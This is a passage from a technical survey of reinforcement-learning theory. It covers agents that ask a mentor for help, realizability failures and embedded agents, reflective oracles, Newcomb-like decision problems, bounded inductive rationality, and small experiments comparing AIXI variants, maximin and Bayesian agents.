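This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues represent situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divide that range into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, with $L=1$. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Each wrong guess has, on average, about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. In general, if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches one.

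The agent therefore also needs to know a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. The *VC dimension* of such a class is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension $d$ is enough if situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. A number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 sets the limit, and lower values allow more concentration. Plaut and colleagues prove that a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, is enough when an adversary can choose each situation exactly. They also show that an agent can succeed with some classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, but they don't settle whether a finite VC dimension is always enough in this setting.

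Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward under such conditions in an MDP with traps and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, assuming local generalisation for next-state probabilities. At each step the agent predicts the mentor's action. It then looks through the earlier situations where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows its prediction, but occasionally asks anyway to improve later predictions.

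Over $T$ steps, with situations described by $n$ numbers, the threshold distance is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The total extra risk of an irreparable mistake is at most $L$ times this distance times the expected number of wrong predictions, and it goes to zero as $T$ grows. Since one such mistake can cost at most $T$ in reward, the regret is at most of order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big),$$

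and the number of questions grows with the same power of $T$. Regret here is the difference between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have reached heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent gets no credit for making the best of hell.

Both bounds are sublinear, but only just if $n$ is large. Leaving out constants and the other factors, they imply the following.

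| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with questions after a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{4}$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{8}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

The agent also has to observe the full state and measure similarity without error, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. It only matches its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best policy. In return, it needs no hypotheses about how the environment works, although it must know in advance a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

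## When the hypotheses leave out the true world or the agent itself

Nearly every guarantee so far depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption usually fails for an agent that is part of a larger world, because an exact hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself and everything around it, including other agents.

### An agent smaller than its world

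Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, model an agent as a program that runs inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour $k$ steps ahead therefore generally requires the current colours of $(2k+1)^2$ cells, or 40,401 cells for 100 steps. An agent made of 10,000 cells can't store that many colours, and it also needs some of its cells for computing. An agent can predict further ahead if it is larger or if its surroundings follow a simple pattern, but the world always has more capacity than any agent inside it.

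Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem either. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so a world that contains AIXI may not be among its hypotheses.

### How a Bayesian becomes certain of a falsehood

Aryal and colleagues warn that Bayesian agents can become confidently wrong when none of their hypotheses is true. Suppose button A always gives a reward of 0.55, and button B gives a reward of 1 on a random half of its presses. The agent has only two hypotheses about B, that it pays 60% of the time and that it pays 30% of the time, and gives them equal weight. It then sees a record of 100 presses of B, 50 of which paid. The ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to this record is

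$$\frac{0.6^{50}\times 0.4^{50}}{0.3^{50}\times 0.7^{50}}=\Big(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\Big)^{50}\approx 794,$$

so the agent becomes 99.9% certain that B pays 60% of the time. It presses B from then on and earns 0.5 per press on average, when it could have had 0.55.

Further evidence only makes the agent more certain of the 60% hypothesis. If B gave a reward 60% of the time, the chance of 500 or fewer rewards in 1,000 presses would be less than one in a billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 30% hypothesis fits the record even worse.

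The optimist's likelihood test makes the same comparison. With a threshold of 0.001, it removes the 30% hypothesis after about 104 presses, leaving only the other hypothesis, which is also false. A maximin agent that keeps both hypotheses presses A, because B is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. An infra-Bayesian designer could replace both hypotheses with a single true one, that B gives a reward between 30% and 60% of the time.

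### Hypotheses about other learners

Realizability is especially hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents that learn. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. To predict the second player, the first needs hypotheses about how the second learns, but how the second learns depends on its own hypotheses about the first. If each player tries to simulate the other, neither simulation finishes.

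In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeatedly play a known game and see each other's moves. They proved that the players eventually come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning roughly that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

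It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best responses to beliefs about their own members. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who is sure that its opponent will start defecting at a certain step does best to start one step earlier, and that strategy is also in the class. The class of all computable strategies doesn't work, because the best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

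In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve the problem with *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program $T$ outputs $\alpha$ greater than $p$?" It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$, no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal. The program $T$ can itself consult the oracle.

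The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output $\alpha$ with probability above one half, then output $\beta$ if the answer is yes and $\alpha$ if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly one half, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

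An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. With values between 0 and 1, it considers a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V^{*}(h\alpha)-V^{*}(h\beta)\big),$$

where $V^{*}(h\alpha)$ is the best value attainable after taking action $\alpha$, and asks whether this probability is above one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. The best response to strategies that use the oracle is therefore another strategy that uses the oracle. If the two actions have equal value, the oracle may choose at random, so expected-reward maximisers can end up playing matching pennies unpredictably, as its equilibrium requires.

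The resulting class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Earlier impossibility theorems don't apply to it. John Nachbar's theorem, for example, requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised strategy was reasonably likely to take. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy in their class for which the class contains no such deterministic strategy.

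They also prove a result for players who know neither the game nor one another's strategies, and may not know that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, because Bayesian players may stop exploring too early. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response then approaches one.

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although it can't determine how close its guesses are. The assumption that all players share the same oracle is more doubtful. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for people, but more reasonable for an agent that uses the oracle to predict itself.

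### Agents that predict themselves

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own later behaviour and optimises only the next action:

$$a\in\arg\max_{a'}V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha').$$

Here $\xi$ is a mixture of environments, as before, and $\zeta$ is a mixture of policies that represents the agent's beliefs about itself.

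Catt and colleagues' results suggest that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but only if the agent's own policy is in the class of policies it considers. They didn't construct a class with this property. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, but leave open a second, technical condition about how the agent behaves after histories that its own policy would not produce. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI also has to explore enough to learn an accurate model of the world.

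The two-button machine shows why predictions about unvisited histories matter. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5, and B gives a reward of 1, but only from the third consecutive press. Suppose the agent knows this but expects to go back to A after any press of B. With $\gamma=0.9$, pressing B is worth $0.9\times 5=4.5$, which is less than the 5 it gets from always pressing A. The agent therefore presses A forever and never finds out whether it would have gone back. If it had correctly predicted that it would keep pressing B, the first press would have been worth 8.1.

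Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if a single program had produced all of it. A hypothesis can then gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the rewards poorly.

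Researchers had usually assumed that this approach fails, and Wyeth and Hutter prove a limited version of that claim. In their example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice, but for some sequence of actions joint AIXI's forecasts never converge to this rule. The failure depends on the universal prior's probabilities adding up to less than 1. If the agent rescales its forecasts to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

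The sequence of actions in this proof is incomputable and chosen to cause the failure. Joint AIXI might never produce it, so nobody knows whether the agent would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and includes the process generating its own actions among its hypotheses. They consider its main limitation to be that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

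In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent's own behaviour, so the agent can use its own choices as evidence about similar agents.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$ expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.71. In standard game theory, the agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other player does.

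The universal prior favors such beliefs because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, but that information could be far too weak to support cooperation. Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge towards a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices.

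### When the world responds to the policy

An environment, as defined so far, responds only to the history and the latest action. Real surroundings may also respond to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that simulate the agent and reward it based on its hypothetical behaviour.

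*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car tests careful driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days, and the experiment may favour careful driving. But once people know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often. The experiment then underestimates how much careful driving slows the car down.

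The best-known example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains \$1,000 and an opaque box contains either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

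*Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking one, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. The evidential expected value is \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both. The causal expected value is \$500,000 for taking one box and \$501,000 for taking both.

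Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to agents that take many actions. Their agent's world has a hidden state $s$, such as the contents of the opaque box, which may be related to the agent's actions. The rules differ in what they treat as evidence about $s$ when they predict the next observation $e$ after history $h$:

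- causal: $\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$
- action-evidential: $\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$
- policy-evidential: $\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,\pi)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,\pi)$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the world, $a$ is its next action and $\pi$ is its plan for the rest of its life. All three rules treat past actions as evidence. The causal theory has only one sequential version because it never treats planned actions as evidence, so it makes no difference whether the agent considers one action or a whole plan.

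The evidential theory has its own difficult case, the *toxoplasmosis problem*. A parasite makes people unwell and also makes them more likely to pet cats. Petting a cat is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an evidential agent refuses. In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Everitt and colleagues calculated what each rule recommends.

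| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| With an optional contract that penalises taking both | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | signs, one box |
| With a chance to look inside first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
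| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | sees doctor, pets |

The contract costs \$300,000. The causal agent signs it only if the prediction comes afterwards, because signing can then influence the prediction. The evidential agents avoid looking because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it plans not to pet any kitten it meets and treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy.

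Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much the agent ends up with. They don't accept either theory as the final answer, because the causal rule does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rules do badly in the toxoplasmosis problem. The causal rule also depends on how the designer describes the problem. If the designer treats all uncertainty as chance in the environment and none of it as a hidden state, the causal rule leads to the same choices as the action-evidential one, even though the observable probabilities haven't changed.

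### What value-based learners settle on

These rules assume that the agent already has an accurate model. Bell and colleagues ask what happens when an agent instead learns by trial and error. They consider *value-based* learners, which estimate each action's value from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probability $p$ of taking one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box is therefore worth $10p$ on average and taking both is worth $10p+5$. The agent's average reward is

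$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,$$

which is highest if it always takes one box. But for any fixed $p$, the agent earns 5 more when it takes both, so a value-based learner moves towards taking both. It ends up with 5 per round, half of what it could have had.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its value estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest estimate. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb problem. The accuracy condition normally requires the agent to keep trying every action. If it stops taking both boxes early in learning, it can settle on taking only one.

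A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities and survives if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other one. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that takes the action it currently prefers, except for increasingly rare random exploration, never does this, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which even learners that mix their actions more gradually can't converge.

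Aryal and colleagues test a different approach, in which an infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. If the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$ and the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the agent's average reward is

$$10\big(p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big)+(1-p).$$

This rises with $p$ if $10(2\alpha-1)>1$, so taking one box is best when the accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. In simulations, the agent chose the best policy throughout.

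However, the agent knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Because there was only one hypothesis, an expected-reward maximiser that compared whole policies would have made the same choices. The test therefore supports comparing policies instead of actions, but it isn't evidence for the maximin rule.

### Judging hypotheses by what they deliver

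An agent doesn't necessarily need a true hypothesis about the world. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of $\pi$. The only guidance from standard decision theory is to calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible if the agent can't predict such digits better than chance.

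A second problem arises when payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option 0 yields 0.5, and option 1 yields 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew all the facts would know which option it was going to choose and would prefer the other one, so no deterministic agent can both know all the facts and choose the option it prefers.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, a hypothesis recommends an action at each step and promises a reward for it. It doesn't have to describe how the world works. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and it has to meet two conditions:

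1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by taking the recommended action. It can reject the hypothesis indefinitely only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

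On the machine that misled the Bayesian, a hypothesis that recommends B and promises 0.6 falls short by 0.1 per test on average, so the agent can reject it. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.55 never falls short. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least 0.55, and by the first condition it must also earn that much on average, which requires pressing A almost all the time. This holds even if none of its hypotheses describes B correctly. By the same argument, the agent chooses option 0 in the self-referential problem.

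Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction at every step. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its current wealth. The winner determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A small allowance lets every hypothesis keep bidding from time to time. If hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ at step $n$, all the allowances over the first million steps add up to about 24. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this sum, so the average per step soon becomes negligible. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses.

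In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box if the predictor foresees each of its actual choices, because the hypothesis that taking one box yields a million dollars is then right whenever the agent tests it. This argument doesn't apply to the version that Bell and colleagues study, where an agent that nearly always takes both boxes would usually find the opaque box empty when it tried taking one.

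Two such agents can learn to cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may also settle on many other outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when these agents play a game, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. The standard therefore doesn't determine which of these outcomes the agents will reach.

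It also describes only behaviour in the limit and considers only the reward for the current decision. An agent can therefore meet it while ignoring how its actions affect its later choices, which is a serious limitation if mistakes can be permanent. On the three-button machine, suppose a hypothesis recommends C and promises a reward of 1. That is more than an agent that presses A expects to earn, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. If the machine is harsh, the test burns out the circuit. The agent can still meet both conditions afterwards, because every hypothesis that promises a reward from then on fails its tests.

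## Experiments comparing the rules

Researchers have compared these rules only on small problems, such as two-armed bandits and mazes with 100 tiles. None of the tests includes all four rules, and none includes Sunehag and Hutter's optimist.

### Searching a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports the first experimental comparison of AIXI's variants. The agents searched a 10 × 10 maze for the one tile that gave rewards. An agent on that tile received a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. It lost 1 for each step elsewhere and 10 for walking into a wall. The agent saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls, so it had to stand on a tile to find out whether it gave rewards.

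In the main tests, the agents knew the layout and gave every open tile the same prior probability of being the right one. They therefore had at most 100 hypotheses, including the true one. Each agent had 50 runs, typically of 200 steps. Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), describes the tests in more detail.

Thompson sampling did much worse than the expected-reward maximiser, even though it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the maximiser is not. None of its 50 runs found the paying tile in the first 50 steps. After each draw, the agent walks to one tile and waits there until the next draw. This wastes time, because the paying tile has only a $0.25^4\approx 0.4\%$ chance of paying nothing four times in a row. The maximiser moves on as soon as other tiles look more promising. The result is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the long run.

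The maximiser's known weaknesses also appeared. In one test, Aslanides gave it a dogmatic prior, under which the tiles next to its starting corner were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent stayed there for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps. In a 20 × 20 maze with several reward tiles, Aslanides and colleagues show a maximiser settling on a poor one and never finding a better one.

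Other agents in the tests ignored reward and only explored. With a more flexible model that also required learning the layout, an agent that maximised information gain visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps. Two agents that looked for improbable observations visited 87% and 73%. When Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting tile, these two watched the noise and stopped exploring. The information-gain agent ignored the noise because it could learn nothing from it.

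### What the planner hides

Because none of these agents could calculate exactly what its rule recommends, each estimated the value of its actions from 600 simulated futures, usually six steps long. The tests used a discount factor of 0.99, which puts about 94% of the total discount weight beyond the sixth step. Even an agent that knew which tile gave reward received less than the optimal amount, because its planner wasted simulations on plans such as "left, right, left, right".

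This short horizon especially hurt Thompson sampling. If the agent sampled a hypothesis that put the rewarding tile more than six steps away, its planner found no reward and the agent did nothing useful. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap narrowed, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with a hundred. Some of Thompson sampling's poor performance was therefore due to how the experiment allocated computation.

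Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. All three did about equally well in 10 × 10 mazes. In 20 × 20 mazes, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, probably because of the planning horizon again. Inq's stronger guarantee gave it no visible advantage over BayesExp in these mazes, where exploring well just means visiting new tiles, which both agents do. Inq's expeditions were also limited to six steps, and the chance that Inq would choose the same six-step expedition at all six steps is at most about one in 256 trillion. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the long expeditions that Inq's proof depends on.

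The two agents that looked for improbable observations collected more reward than the maximiser, which had the same prior, horizon and number of simulations. They ended up on the paying tile because its random payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. Aslanides had expected that no agent with the same prior would collect more reward than the maximiser. He considered two explanations, a bug and an easier planning problem for the other two agents, but found neither convincing, and the result remains unexplained.

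The choice of maze may partly explain the result. A Bayesian agent that plans perfectly has the highest average reward over all the tile positions its prior allows, but another agent can do better for any particular position. Aslanides used the same maze for every run, with the reward tile in a corner.

Another agent in the tests acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list until an observation rules it out. It beat the maximiser in a maze where the right tile always gave a reward, because the hypothesis for that tile came early in its list. When rewards were random, it waited on the first tile for the entire run, because no number of missed rewards could strictly rule that tile out.

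The two accounts of the experiments disagree about how the more flexible model affected the maximiser's performance. In both, the agent explored more, but it performed significantly better according to the paper and earned considerably less reward according to the thesis.

### Too little and too much optimism

Aslanides left an optimistic version of AIXI for future work. The closest evidence comes from ordinary MDPs, where *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) tests an algorithm that must reach a goal at the lowest cost. The algorithm draws several models from its posterior and plans with the most favourable one. Its guarantee requires the number of draws to grow with the logarithm of the running time. In randomly generated MDPs, however, planning with several draws made the algorithm explore too much.

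A separate setting controls how much optimism the prior contains. At 0, the algorithm explored too little, and at 0.10 it needed far more data to correct its optimism. Sunehag and Hutter's weak axioms do not specify the degree of optimism, and these tests suggest that it can matter a lot in practice.

### Two bandits with unknown odds

Aryal and colleagues ran the only direct test of the maximin rule, using their infra-Bayesian agent. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set of priors has only one member. They then tested it on a two-armed bandit in which each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step. The agent's only information about these chances was that the first arm's was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8.

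The maximin agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent averages 0.3 less per pull than it would with the first arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm can average 0.5 less per pull than it would with the second, if the chances are 0.3 and 0.8.

A Bayesian agent has little reason to pull the first arm. In the experiment, each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and only one of the four combinations favours the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the permitted chances leads to the same choice as maximin, since it gives the first arm an average chance of 0.5 and the second 0.6. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian agent can do badly with an unfortunate prior, which nobody disputed. It doesn't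 involve learning either, because the maximin agent would keep pulling the second arm whatever it observed.

The second bandit does require learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a *safe* world, these are the only payoffs. In a *risky* world, pulling the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls.

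The maximin agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward and with Thompson sampling. Regret in the table is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
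|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Maximin | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

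In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the expected regret. The maximin agent typically pulls that arm once before learning to avoid it. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe reveals the trap. With a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, the chance of at least one in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed 65%. Thompson sampling did little better with the same prior, because it also nearly always acts as if the world were safe.

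The maximin agent's caution increases its regret in safe worlds. Each pull of the poorer arm loses 0.4, so its median regret of 39.6 means it pulled that arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run. The Bayesian agent's median regret of 0.4 doesn't reflect rare disasters, but including them would still leave it with less regret than the maximin agent. An agent that pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe loses about 610 on average in a risky world, which adds only about 6 to its average regret if 1% of worlds are risky.

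The Bayesian agent fails only if its prior is very wrong. If it gives a risky world probability $\alpha$, it expects $0.7-10\alpha$ from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying arm whenever $\alpha$ is above about 4%. A Bayesian agent that considers safe and risky worlds equally likely should behave almost exactly like the maximin agent, including its losses in safe worlds. The experiment measures what each agent loses when its assumption about danger is wrong, but it can't determine which assumption a designer should make.

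Aryal and colleagues present the maximin rule as a remedy for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. This bandit experiment doesn't test that claim, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses include both the safe and the risky worlds, and the agent errs only in how it weights them.

### Learning without planning

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW, Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI. Both agents use *context tree weighting*, a fast method for averaging over many models that predict the next bit from recent bits. Only MC-AIXI-CTW plans, which it does by simulation.

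The agents played three small games, with eight runs of each. The first was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The second was Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, and the third was a search for a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better in all three for the same computing time.

Much of this advantage comes from speed. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps in each game, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000. Kim and Lee also cut the number of simulations per move on the grid to 40 to limit the running time. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

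The settings for random exploration matter too. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW started with a 99.9% chance of acting at random, which was multiplied by 0.99999 at each step. When its learning period ended after 5,000 steps, the chance was still about 95%. AIQI's chance fell ten times as fast.

Both agents therefore explored mostly by acting at random. In theory, AIQI also explores this way but AIXI explores by planning ahead, so the tests provide little evidence about AIXI's kind of exploration. Kim and Lee used fewer predictors than their theorem requires, because they regard the extra ones as needed only for the proof. The tests support the practical case for predicting reward directly when computing time is short, but they don't help to decide whether an agent with enough time should maximise expected reward under one prior.

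### Measuring irrational behaviour

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define rationality by an agent's actions instead of its decision rule. They object that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms exclude many common algorithms, including those that explore by acting at random with a small probability. In their own definition, an action is *perfectly rational* if no other action has a higher true value in the environment where the agent is deployed. The loss from action $a$ in state $s$ is

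$$\mathcal{L}(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a')-Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ and then acting optimally.

The *rational risk gap* is the difference between the total of these losses over an episode in deployment and the average total in training. It measures how well behaviour in training predicts irrationality in deployment. The gap has a proven upper bound that grows with the difference between the two environments and with the flexibility of the value functions the agent can learn.

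Qian and colleagues tested these predictions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action, on two standard grid tasks called Taxi and Cliff Walking. A random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time in training and never in deployment. Penalising large weights in the network reduced the average gap over five runs from about 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. A tenth of that penalty reduced the gap in Cliff Walking only to 204. Training on varied versions of the environment also reduced the gap, but raising the rate of random actions in training increased it.

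An agent that is equally bad in training and deployment has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't mean that an agent is rational. The underlying loss also depends on facts the agent may be unable to know. On the three-button machine, the only perfectly rational first action is C if the machine is generous and A if it is harsh. Pressing B first loses 1 on the generous machine and 0.5 on the harsh one, so it counts as irrational on both. But testing B has the highest expected value for an agent that considers the two machines equally likely and has a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that presses C on a whim and happens to have a generous machine is perfectly rational by this definition. Qian and colleagues chose an objective standard deliberately, partly because they consider the training of modern models too opaque to judge an agent by what it could have known.
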